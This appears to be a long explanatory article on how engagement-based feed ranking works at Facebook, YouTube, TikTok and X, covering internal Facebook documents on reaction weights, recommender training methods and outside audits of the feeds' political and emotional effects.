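The change worked at first by the company's own metrics. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to an internal note that Metz describes, time spent looking at the News Feed rose. Both could be true if people spent less time elsewhere on Facebook, such as in its separate video section.

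By April 2018 staff had found that the new objective was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook was using a mixture of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to get people to open Facebook more often. The company therefore had a commercial reason to revise its formula, apart from the complaints about angry posts.

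### Complaints from publishers and parties

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. In many of the comments, people criticised BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. If every comment was long enough to be "significant" and came from a stranger, the comments alone would have earned 144,000 points, the same as 144,000 likes. Peretti said that BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care spread poorly, and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

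Peretti had a reason to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's researchers took his complaint seriously enough to check it. In November 2018 one of them found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments on the post were more negative. This gives publishers a reason to provoke people, but it doesn't prove that MSI created the pattern, because an angry discussion may attract clicks under any ranking. Other staff found that misinformation and violent content were far more common among reshared posts, which the formula favoured. In a Facebook survey in the summer of 2018, many users thought their feeds had become worse.

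Political parties in Europe told Facebook that the change had made politics nastier. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in negative campaigning, and researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. A party that attacks its opponents has an interest in blaming the algorithm, but these parties were admitting to something unflattering, and those in several countries described the same incentive.

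Hagey and Horwitz also cite research by the risk-protection firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on Spanish political Facebook pages rose by 43%. This is much weaker evidence, because the rise covers the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism, when people had many reasons to be angry that were unrelated to Facebook.

### How the angry reaction lost its weight

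Besides liking a post, Facebook users could react with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry". Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (The Washington Post) that from 2017 the ranking gave each of these reactions five times the weight of a like. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and suggests a stronger feeling. A staff member warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

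People also meant different things by the same emoji. Zuckerberg publicly encouraged users to choose "angry" to show they disliked something, although they would then see more posts like it. Another employee noted that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction in stages:

| Period | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 likes | 5 likes |
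| From 2018 | 4 likes | 4 likes |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 likes | 1.5 likes |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 likes |

Facebook could have acted sooner on angry reactions. In 2019 its data scientists found that these reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, misinformation and anti-vaccine posts. Staff proposed lowering their weight that year, and someone suggested removing the button. The company decided at the last minute against a worldwide change because it would have meant treating some emotions differently from others. Employees made serious arguments for caution. One called anger a core human emotion, and another pointed out that angry posts might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes.

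Further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, even from friends. In July 2020, staff were choosing between weights of 0 and 0.5 for the reaction. According to a document Metz quotes, they asked the communications department which would be "more externally defendable". They chose 0, so the final weight partly reflected what Facebook thought it could justify to the public.

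After the change, which Facebook had delayed, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. According to one document, people were as active on Facebook as before. The change to the angry reaction may not have caused all of the improvement, because in the same round of changes Facebook raised the weight of "love" and "sad" and stopped counting single-character comments, which had each been worth 15 likes.

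Facebook had set other weights high to encourage people to use new features. At one point a live video could count for up to 600 times as much as other posts, which helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, the company capped the multiplier at 60.

### Ranking a post for what happens after it is shared

One part of the new ranking, which staff called "downstream MSI", made a post more likely to appear in a user's feed if the system predicted that it would attract many comments and further shares as people passed it on. A false health claim could rise in the feed of a user who was unlikely to react to it, as long as the system predicted that it would do well among the friends of that user's friends.

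In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Later tests showed that reducing the downstream term for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. It was already making similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. She wrote in an internal memo in April 2020 that he was open to testing it but did not think it could apply broadly. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote. Facebook had thus come to use MSI as a guardrail, and was willing to reduce false and divisive posts only if people kept interacting about as much. American states allege that TikTok uses time spent in a similar way. In August 2021 Facebook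 announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for such sensitive subjects.

### Facebook's reply and what the leaked documents support

Facebook disputed much of the journalists' interpretation of the documents. Its spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. She also said Facebook had run three tests before launching MSI. Backstrom said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to limit the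 damage.

Some of the press coverage went further than the documents. Merrill and Oremus wrote that Facebook had programmed the algorithm to push provocative content to users, "including content likely to make them angry". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to this framing and rewrote the opening so that Facebook adds five new emojis and its engineers have to decide how much each should count. The figures support part of that objection. Anger had the same weight as love until September 2020, and a document from that year lists 11 billion love reactions a week and 429 million angry ones, so love earned about 25 times as many points as anger across the whole site.

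But a feed ranks individual posts. At the 2017 weights, a post with 100 likes and 1,000 angry reactions would score 5,100 points, ahead of one with 3,000 likes. Since angry reactions were especially common on misinformation, weighting all emojis equally still helped misinformation spread. The documents support the claim that Facebook's formula did this and that staff knew by 2019, but they don't show that anyone set out to make users angry.

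The evidence about Zuckerberg is thinner because Stepanov's memo is one employee's record of a meeting. The memo is good evidence that Zuckerberg set a condition on the change, but it can't show how he weighed misinformation against the company's growth. The public record is also incomplete because Cameron and colleagues, who published many of the documents with help from independent experts, left out two instalments of an internal series explaining MSI that contained sensitive information.

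### Surveys join the formula for Reels

Facebook has since begun using surveys directly to rank Reels, its short videos. In January 2026, Meta described the User True Interest Survey model, a small extra model that it trained on users' answers to the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The model predicts the chance that a given user would call a given video a good match.

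The survey model's main inputs are the larger ranking model's predictions about the user and the video. Meta's engineers added features for the user's behaviour and interests and for the content of the video. Because the survey model reuses existing predictions, it has much less to learn. Thousands of answers a day would be too few to train a large model of people's tastes from scratch, but they can be enough to teach a small one which combinations of predicted behaviour go with real interest. The new model finds 66.1% of the videos that users call a match, compared with 45.4% under the earlier rules, and its accuracy is 71.5%, up from 59.5%.

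Meta uses the survey alongside engagement, and calls the predicted match "one of the inputs" to its ranking. A video with a high prediction gets a modest boost, and one with a low prediction moves down. The live test that raised survey ratings and total engagement also reduced violations of content rules by 0.34%. Meta says every use of the model it has launched improved its main measure of whether users come back.

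Bakhshi and colleagues, who all work at Meta, show how such an adjustment can work. They tested a different question on a video feed on a social media platform that they don't name: how likely are you to return to view more posts like this? A model predicts the probability $p$ of a positive answer for every pairing of user and video, and the system adjusts the existing score accordingly:

$$\text{new score} = \begin{cases} \text{old score} + \alpha & \text{if } p > 0.76 \\ \text{old score} & \text{if } 0.38 \le p \le 0.76 \\ \text{old score} - \beta\,(0.38 - p) & \text{if } p < 0.38 \end{cases}$$

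Staff can tune $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which set the sizes of the boost and the demotion. They chose the thresholds to limit mistakes. Above the 0.76 threshold, about 80% of positive predictions are right, and when a prediction is uncertain, the old score stays the same. In a two-week test, taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6% and reports of bad content by 1.36%. Visits per user rose by only 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large.

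The team chose this question because it predicts behaviour better than the alternatives. Without survey answers, their model predicted with 78% accuracy whether a user would return the next day. Adding users' answers about how likely they were to return raised accuracy to 83%. Answers about whether a video matched the user's interests, the question used for Reels, raised it only to 78.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Answers to "Was this video worth your time?" didn't improve it. These results don't contradict Meta's claim that the Reels model improved retention, because an answer about one video may reveal little about whether that person returns the next day, even if a feed of better matches brings people back over time.

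A survey question can therefore be a proxy for the company's goals as well as for the user's. The average answers to "will you return?" and "was it worth your time?" correlate at 0.63, but someone who can't stop scrolling might truthfully answer yes to the first and no to the second. If a company picks its survey question by how well it predicts return visits, it will drop the second question, where this person would have complained.

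## How the models learn what to show

People choose which events count and how much, and a trained model predicts those events for each user and video. The model learns from a log of what the platform showed each user and what the user did next. In 2019 YouTube's log grew by hundreds of billions of entries a day, according to Zhao and colleagues.

Engineers call one showing of one video to one user an impression, and each impression can supply several labels. If a viewer clicks, watches for four minutes and leaves without pressing "like", the labels are yes for the click, 4 for the minutes watched and no for the like. For yes-or-no events, the loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. For amounts, the loss is the square of the error, so an error of four minutes adds four times as much to the loss as an error of two minutes. Few viewers answer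 surveys, so most of the training data come from behaviour.

### Embeddings

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described how YouTube rebuilt its recommender with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. One network picked candidates from millions of videos by predicting, from a user's past activity, which the user would watch next. Another network ranked those candidates. Downes notes, in a post of the same title, that the models had about one billion parameters and learned from hundreds of billions of examples.

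Such a network represents every user and every video by an embedding, a list of numbers whose values come from training. To compare a user with a video, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It then turns these totals into probabilities:

$$P(\text{video } a) = \frac{e^{\,s \cdot v_a}}{\sum_b e^{\,s \cdot v_b}}$$

where $s$ is the user's list, $v_a$ is the list for video $a$, and the sum runs over all the videos. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lists have only two entries, that the user's list is (2, 1), and that there are three videos:

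| Video | Embedding | Total | Probability | Probability after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | (1, 0) | 2 | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| Jazz | (0, 1) | 1 | 25.9% | 41.5% |
| Cooking | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3.5% | 3.8% |

After the user plays the jazz video, training adjusts the numbers by gradient descent. It calculates whether a small increase in each number would raise or lower the loss, then moves that number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the jazz video's list moves towards the user's, to about (0.15, 1.07), and the tennis video's list moves away, to about (0.86, −0.07). The jazz video's probability rises to 41.5%. Real systems take much smaller steps, because each example is one of billions.

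Whenever a tennis fan plays the jazz video, training adjusts the video's list of numbers in a similar way, so videos that share an audience end up with similar lists. A model can therefore come to recommend jazz to tennis viewers. Engineers don't decide what any of the numbers stands for.

### Position bias

The log contains no reactions to videos that the system never showed. Even for the videos it did show, a click may reflect the old ranking more than the viewer's preference. Zhao and colleagues point out that people sometimes click a video because it is at the top of the list, although they would have preferred another. A model that treats every click as a sign of preference learns to rank highly whatever the previous model ranked highly, and its recommendations then produce the next batch of clicks.

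On YouTube's "Up Next" panel, the share of viewers who click falls steadily from the first position to the ninth. Part of the fall is deserved, since the system tries to put the best videos first, and part of it is position bias, the tendency to click whatever is near the top. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues added a small side network to the main one:

$$P(\text{click}) = \sigma\big(u(\text{user, video}) + b(\text{position, device})\big)$$

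The main network computes $u$, the video's appeal to the user, and the side network computes $b$, the advantage of the position. The function $\sigma$ turns the sum $u + b$ into a probability between 0 and 1. If $u$ is −3 and the top position adds 1, the model predicts a 12% chance of a click there, compared with 5% in a position that adds nothing. Training can therefore attribute some of the clicks at the top to the position. The side network also takes the device into account, because the effect of position varies with the screen. When the system ranks new videos, it ignores position and compares them only on appeal.

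In a live test, this raised engagement by 0.24%. Giving the position to the main network as one more feature, a common alternative, lowered it by 0.07%. But the method can separate a video's appeal from the effect of its position only if similar videos have appeared in different positions. If the old system always put football highlights first, the log has no record of how they do in fifth place. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the data probably contain other biases, some of them unknown.

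The problem is harder for apps like TikTok, which show one full-screen video at a time, because the user has to watch or skip each video before reaching the next. *Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) reports that position bias is stronger in such feeds, and that models trained on watch time tend to favour shorter videos.

### Trying videos the model would not have picked

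YouTube's 2016 system avoided part of the problem by learning from everything people watched, including videos they had found without a recommendation, according to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017). If enough people find a new video through links from friends, the model can start to recommend it.

A platform can also explore, which means showing some items that the model does not rank highest to see how people react. The simplest way is to pick a few videos at random. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, rejected this for YouTube because it would probably lead to inappropriate recommendations. Instead, they drew videos at random according to the model's probabilities. In the example with three videos, this method would show jazz about one time in four and cooking about one time in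 thirty, while always taking the most likely video would show tennis every time. YouTube limited the draw to videos to which the model gave a fairly high probability, and filled some of the places with the top choices.

The engineers first checked whether the randomness would put viewers off, and found no significant change in viewing time. Then they tested whether the extra data improved the model. They gave 90% of users the ordinary system and split the rest into two groups of 5%. The first group also had the ordinary system, with a model trained on data from that group and the 90%. The second group got random draws, from a model trained on data from that group and the 90%. Both models therefore learned from the same amount of data, but only the second model's data included any from exploration. Viewing time was 0.07% higher in the group with random draws. YouTube later launched the random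 draws for everyone, and Chen and colleagues expected larger gains from this because so little of the test's data had come from exploration.

### How quickly a user's action changes the model

When someone watches a video, the system can add it to their history at once. The model then makes different predictions for that user because its input has changed, even if its parameters are the same. A feed can therefore adapt within minutes without the model being retrained. Training the model on that viewing event changes its parameters, which can also affect what other people see.

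*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ByteDance built to speed up training. Engineers first train a model on stored data in the ordinary way. Once the model is live, a program matches each click or like with the features the model used for that item and sends the pair to the training computers as a new example. Every minute or so, those computers send updated embeddings to the computers that serve users.

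A whole model is several terabytes, which is too much to copy every minute. But only a small fraction of users and items are active in a short period, so only their embeddings change. If 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each change in a minute, the system sends about 400 megabytes. The layers of the network that combine embeddings into predictions change much more slowly, and Monolith sends them once a day, when traffic is low. A like can therefore alter the live embeddings within minutes, whereas in the YouTube experiments of Chen and colleagues, new events took up to a day to enter training.

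Liu and colleagues measured the benefit by the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen item that people clicked than to one they didn't. On public advertising data, this was about 79.4% without continuous training, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with updates every half hour. Most of the gain came with the five-hourly updates, and going from hourly to half-hourly added very little. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved the same measure by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. That gain is far larger, but the test compared continuous training with none, so it doesn't show that updating every minute is better than updating every hour.

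The speed makes Monolith less reliable. Saving a copy of such a large model takes computing power, so Monolith does it only once a day. If a training computer fails, up to a day of its learning is lost. Liu and colleagues give an example with 1,000 computers and 15 million daily users. If each computer has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, one fails about every ten days, and the model loses a day's feedback from some 15,000 users. The researchers expected this to hurt the predictions and were surprised to find almost no effect.

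Monolith also saves memory by not storing embeddings for users and items that have appeared only a few times, since there is too little data to learn good ones. A new video gets an embedding only after it has appeared enough times, so a creator with a small audience gains little from fast updates at first.

Liu and colleagues mention short videos as a reason for building Monolith, but they don't mention TikTok. They say Monolith is used in BytePlus Recommend, a service that ByteDance sells to other businesses. TikTok may well use something similar, but the paper doesn't show how fast the model behind TikTok's feed is retrained.

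### Rewarding a run of recommendations

The models described so far predict what a user will do with one video. Suppose a user would watch video A for three minutes and then close the app, but would watch video B for two minutes and then ten minutes of other videos. A model that predicts viewing time for each video puts A first. Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning that trains a system on the rewards that follow its actions. A system trained this way can put B first because it counts all twelve minutes.

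Chen and colleagues used it for one of the models that pick YouTube's candidates. Its objective is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is what the system knows about the user at step $t$, $a_t$ is the video it recommends, and $r$ is the reward for the user's reaction. The engineers designed $r$ to reflect various user activities, and a video with no clicks gets zero reward. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes, and in practice later rewards count for somewhat less than immediate ones. Because the sum includes later behaviour, such a system could in principle increase its total reward by changing what the user wants.

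Chen and colleagues describe the goal as long-term satisfaction, but in their live tests they added up the rewards over only 4 to 10 hours. That period can include the rest of an evening's viewing, but it is too short to show whether someone regrets the evening or leaves YouTube a month later.

### Correcting for what the old system showed

The training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes the policy more likely to repeat each recommendation in the log, in proportion to the reward that followed. This works well when the policy learns from its own recent choices. But YouTube's log came mostly from older versions of the policy and from other models, so a video had more chances to earn rewards if those had shown it often.

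A simulation by Chen and colleagues shows how badly this can go wrong. Ten videos are worth from 1 to 10 points, and an old policy showed the 1-point video ten times as often as the 10-point one. Without a correction, the new policy chooses each video in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. This product is the same for the worst video (1 × 10) and the best (10 × 1), so the new policy recommends each about 5% of the time and recommends mediocre videos more often.

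The off-policy correction multiplies each example by

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the new policy's chance of choosing video $a$ for a user in state $s$, and $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the chance that the old models would have chosen it. If the new policy would choose a video 2% of the time and the old models chose it 0.5% of the time, the example counts four times. With this correction, the policy in the simulation learns always to choose the 10-point video.

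Strictly, the correction should also cover later recommendations, because they would have been different under the new policy. But if ten recommendations in a row each had a ratio of 4, the first would get a weight of more than a million. A few chance viewings could then dominate the training. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current recommendation and capped it at about 20, which makes the estimate slightly wrong but much steadier. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the method by using the ratios from several recommendations in a row.

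In a live test, the correction nearly tripled the share of the model's candidates that were not among the videos it had previously picked most often. Viewing time did not change significantly, but people watched 0.53% more videos. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that people were enjoying YouTube more, which is a generous interpretation because watching more videos in about the same time means spending slightly less time on each.

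Another change helped more. The correction aims at the single best video, but YouTube shows a page of them. In a simulation with one video worth 10 points, one worth 9 and eight worth 1, the corrected policy chose the 10-point video almost every time, and so had no reason to prefer the 9-point video to the rest for the second place. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each update by a further factor:

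$$K\,(1 - \pi(a \mid s))^{K-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of times the system draws a video for the page. With $K = 16$, the factor is close to 16 for a video that the policy almost never draws, and about 0.56 for one with a 20% chance on each draw. Such a video already has a 97% chance of reaching the page, so there is little point in pushing it further, and training can raise others instead. This increased viewing time by 0.85%, although people watched 0.16% fewer videos.

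*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that these gains can't simply be added together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test. The model was one of many that nominated candidate videos, and a separate ranking model decided which of them viewers saw. The results show that YouTube used reinforcement learning in live recommendations, but not that this method controlled the whole feed.

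### Recommenders built like language models

Most recommenders keep a huge table with an embedding for each video. In YouTube's older models, such tables hold the vast majority of the parameters (He et al.), whereas most of a language model's parameters are in the network that computes how words combine. A table works well for memorising who watched what, but the embedding of a video that nobody has watched yet contains no learned information.

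Zhai, Liao and colleagues at Meta took recommenders in this direction in 2024 with a design called HSTU. Their paper, *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, describes "trillion-parameter" models for "generative recommendations" that treat a user's actions as a sequence, like the words of a sentence, and learn to continue it. Two 2025 reports, cited in *Separating Thinking from Spelling for Efficient Generative Recommendation* (2026), cover OneRec, a series of models from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. OneRec generates video identifiers and then uses reinforcement learning to improve them, with another model supplying the rewards.

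YouTube's PLUM started as an ordinary language model, and now generates a series of codes, called a Semantic ID, for each video that a user is likely to click next. To create these codes, existing models summarise the video's pictures, sound and text as lists of numbers, and a network merges them into one list. The system finds the closest match among 2,048 numbered reference lists and uses that match's number as the first code. It then subtracts the match from the merged list and compares the remainder with 1,024 finer reference lists to get the second code, and so on. Three codes allow about a billion combinations.

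Videos with similar content do not always attract similar audiences, so He and colleagues also trained the coding system to give similar codes to videos that people often watch together. A new video still gets its codes from its content alone, so the model can apply what it has learned from similar videos before anyone has watched the new one.

The language model then learned to use the codes by training on about 260 billion tokens of text and codes. Half of the examples were viewing histories, including details such as how much of each video the person had watched. The other half linked the codes to the videos' titles, descriptions and speech transcripts. A final round of training taught it to predict clicks. Not counting the embedding tables, PLUM's network has about 100 times as many parameters as the older model, but it learns from fewer examples, so training takes about the same amount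 of computation.

He and colleagues state that YouTube uses PLUM in production to retrieve candidates for both long videos and Shorts. The blog CreatorSignal, in *YouTube's Satisfaction Algorithm*, says that the full extent of its deployment has not been publicly confirmed, and the paper indeed does not say what share of the videos people see come from PLUM. The blog also credits PLUM with a 4.96% rise in the click-through rate for Shorts in live tests. That is many times the gains reported for long videos, but YouTube learned before 2012 that clicks are easier to get than satisfaction.

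### What engineers can read from a model

If a company has stored the inputs, predictions and weights behind a recommendation, its engineers can explain why a video ranked first. For example, the model may have predicted a 5% chance that the user would comment, and the formula may have given comments a high weight. The engineers can also remove a tennis match from the user's history and run the model again to see whether the predicted chance falls.

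It is much harder to explain the 5% prediction in terms that would mean something to the user. In the jazz example, the video's total after the update is 1.37, of which 0.30 comes from the first number in the lists and 1.07 from the second. This fully explains the arithmetic, but neither number in the lists stands for "music" or "relaxing". Real models pass much longer lists through several layers, where the effect of one number depends on the others, so even this breakdown is not simple.

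YouTube's ranking model contains several small networks, which Zhao and colleagues call experts, and learns how much each prediction should rely on each expert. They plotted these proportions and found that the predictions of satisfaction tended to share a few experts. The plot can help engineers improve the model, but it shows averages over many users, so it can't explain why one person got a certain video.

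Chen and colleagues could not even look up the chance that YouTube would recommend a given video, because many models contributed to the recommendations and the team did not control all of them. They trained another network to estimate the chance from the log.

PLUM can still write text about the videos whose codes it receives, so engineers could prompt it to explain why it recommended a video. But it would generate that explanation by predicting likely words, and the result could sound convincing without matching the calculation that produced the recommendation.

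Fast updates make it even harder to investigate a recommendation afterwards. With a system like Monolith, the embeddings may have changed many times since a user saw a video, and a daily copy of the model won't contain the exact values used. Unless the company also recorded the original scores and any random draws, its engineers may be unable to reproduce or explain the choice.

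## What engagement ranking has been measured to do

None of the scoring formulas described so far has a term for making users angrier, more partisan or less happy. If feeds have these effects, they are side effects of engagement ranking, which ranks items by predicted reactions or watch time. Outside researchers can't inspect the models, so they look for side effects in what a feed shows and how its users change.

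Whether TikTok harms unhappy teenagers by showing them sad videos involves several questions that need different methods. A test account, operated by a researcher or a program, shows how the recommender responds to a fixed pattern of behaviour. Researchers can make the account linger on every sad video and count how many more TikTok recommends. Amnesty International used simulated teenage accounts to test TikTok in 2025, which avoided exposing real children to the videos. But a test account can't show how the videos affect a teenager's mood, or how many teenagers behave the way the account does.

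Viewing histories from real users can show how common feeds of sad videos are, but not whether those feeds made anyone sad, because people who are already sad may choose sad videos. Researchers need a randomised experiment, like the A/B tests that platforms run, to find out whether the feed had an effect. Such an experiment only measures the effect of one feed relative to another, for as long as the experiment lasts.

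### Angrier tweets than people asked for

Twitter, now X, has been easier to study than TikTok because it let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, which listed the newest posts from the accounts they followed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two feeds for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the top ten tweets from each person's ranked feed while hiding the page from them. The researchers mixed these with the ten newest tweets from the person's chronological feed and asked the person to rate each one.

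The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means that a tweet from the ranked feed is angrier than one from the other feed about 63 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
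| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet the people in this study only slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. For politics at least, engagement was a poor proxy for what users said they wanted. Users' choice of whom to follow can't fully explain the anger, since the chronological feed came entirely from accounts they followed.

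Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed from users' stated preferences by picking, from the twenty or so tweets each person had rated, the ten that person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked one, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they got far fewer hostile tweets and did not increase the share from the reader's own side. A platform that ranked by survey answers alone might therefore give people a more pleasant feed with fewer opposing views, although it could look for polite opposing tweets in a much larger pool than twenty.

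The study covers one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also read ten tweets in a row and filled in a form about each, which people don't normally do. Twitter's ranking in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, in much the same way as TikTok's leaked formula, so it is plausible that other feeds that reward replies also favour angry political posts. Facebook's staff came to a similar conclusion about comments on their own site. The effects probably differ in size on other platforms, because people use Twitter for politics more than they use most other platforms, and YouTube and Facebook now also use survey answers in their ranking.

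*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a later study of X, concludes that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. A language model labelled the values that each post expressed, and participants set which values they wanted more of. The resulting order had no correlation with X's own. The paper's conclusion is reasonable for values, but people also open X for news and jokes, and a feed can serve those purposes well while ignoring the settings.

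A paper published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in August 2026 found that X showed more "ragebait", posts that provoke people into replying, to users who call themselves Democrats. The reason is unclear, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Democrats may reply more often to posts they hate, in which case a single formula could treat the two parties differently without anyone intending it. Bonk (2026) reports in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* that X's former head of product responded that the company has since changed the model that predicts replies.

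### Partisan videos on TikTok before the 2024 election

TikTok users choose much less of what they see, so researchers have relied more on test accounts there. The largest political test is *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026). Each week from the end of April to early November 2024, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On its first day, an account played up to 400 videos from channels that favoured one party. For the next six days it played whatever the For You feed served, up to 1,200 videos. Some accounts in Georgia skipped the first day's partisan videos and served as a neutral comparison.

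The phones lost their connections and TikTok detected some of the bots, so only 323 of 567 attempts were usable. The accounts in those attempts received more than 280,000 recommendations. About a quarter of the recommended videos had an English transcript, and three language models classified those videos by majority vote.

Accounts that had watched Republican videos got about 11.5% more material favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more from the opposing side. These figures seem to be percentage points, because the ratio between the two groups was much larger. Attacks on Democrats made up 14.2% of the partisan videos that Democratic accounts received, while attacks on Republicans made up 5.8% of those that Republican accounts received. Videos praising the other party were rare for both, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

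The Democratic accounts' feeds leaned Democratic, and did so more strongly as the election approached, but they leaned less towards their own side than the Republican accounts' feeds did. Some press coverage misreported this result, including Truthout's *TikTok Algorithm Favored Conservative Content in 2024 POTUS Race, Study Suggests*, which says that Democratic accounts were more likely to see Republican posts than Democratic ones.

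The cause of the skew is harder to establish. Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of what the feeds would have looked like if TikTok had ranked videos by publicly visible counts such as likes, comments, plays and followers. The real skew was larger than any of the models predicted. But TikTok ranks videos by predictions about the individual user, including how long that user will watch, and outsiders can't see viewing times. If attacks on Democrats hold people's attention unusually well, ordinary engagement ranking could produce the skew. The team estimated how strong such a hidden signal would have to be to explain the skew, but could not rule one out.

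The accounts' first-day viewing also differed. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that the channels were matched for popularity, but that the Republican ones belonged more often to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders. A model might treat a taste for official speeches differently from a taste for influencers, whatever the party. An earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), reported a "significant Republican bias in TikTok's recommendation algorithm". The published version is rightly more cautious. It describes a skew and states that the data can't determine whether it came from the algorithm's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

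TikTok objected that an experiment with fake accounts does not reflect how people use the app. The objection is fair for any estimate of what the average voter saw, because the bots watched everything passively, whereas a real Democrat might swipe past an attack on Kamala Harris and the feed would adjust. But it doesn't explain why accounts that behaved alike got different results depending on the party. The team also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing content that favoured their own side. Those answers fit the audit, though people's memories of their feeds are unreliable.

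### What real TikTok histories add

In 2025 The Washington Post collected six months of viewing records from more than 1,100 volunteers, according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025). The records list the videos TikTok showed each person, and the Post looked up details of 14.8 million of those videos. The records don't include how long someone watched or whether they tapped "not interested", which are two of the signals the recommender learns from.

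*When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) reports daily viewing times for 800 American users. Light users watched for 32 minutes a day at the start, 45 after a week, 54 after a month and 71 after five months. Heavy users watched for about four hours a day throughout.

These records can't support the headline's claim that TikTok's algorithm "fuels" compulsive viewing. They include no comparison group with a different feed. People who gave up TikTok during those months were probably less likely to volunteer, so the records over-represent those whose use lasted or grew. If the Post sorted people by how much they watched in the first few days, some of the "light" users were watching less than usual that week and would have watched more later under any ranking. Still, a rise from 32 to 71 minutes is large, and is what one would expect if the feed gets better at holding people's attention as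 it learns about them.

In December 2025 the Post published a second analysis, of nearly 900 users, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also ran. It found that mental health videos were "stickier" than videos about politics, cats or Taylor Swift. Users who watched one were shown more of the same than users who watched a video on most other subjects, and the mental health videos were harder to get rid of. One 35-year-old user said she kept finding "more tunnels" and that scrolling past the videos didn't seem to help.

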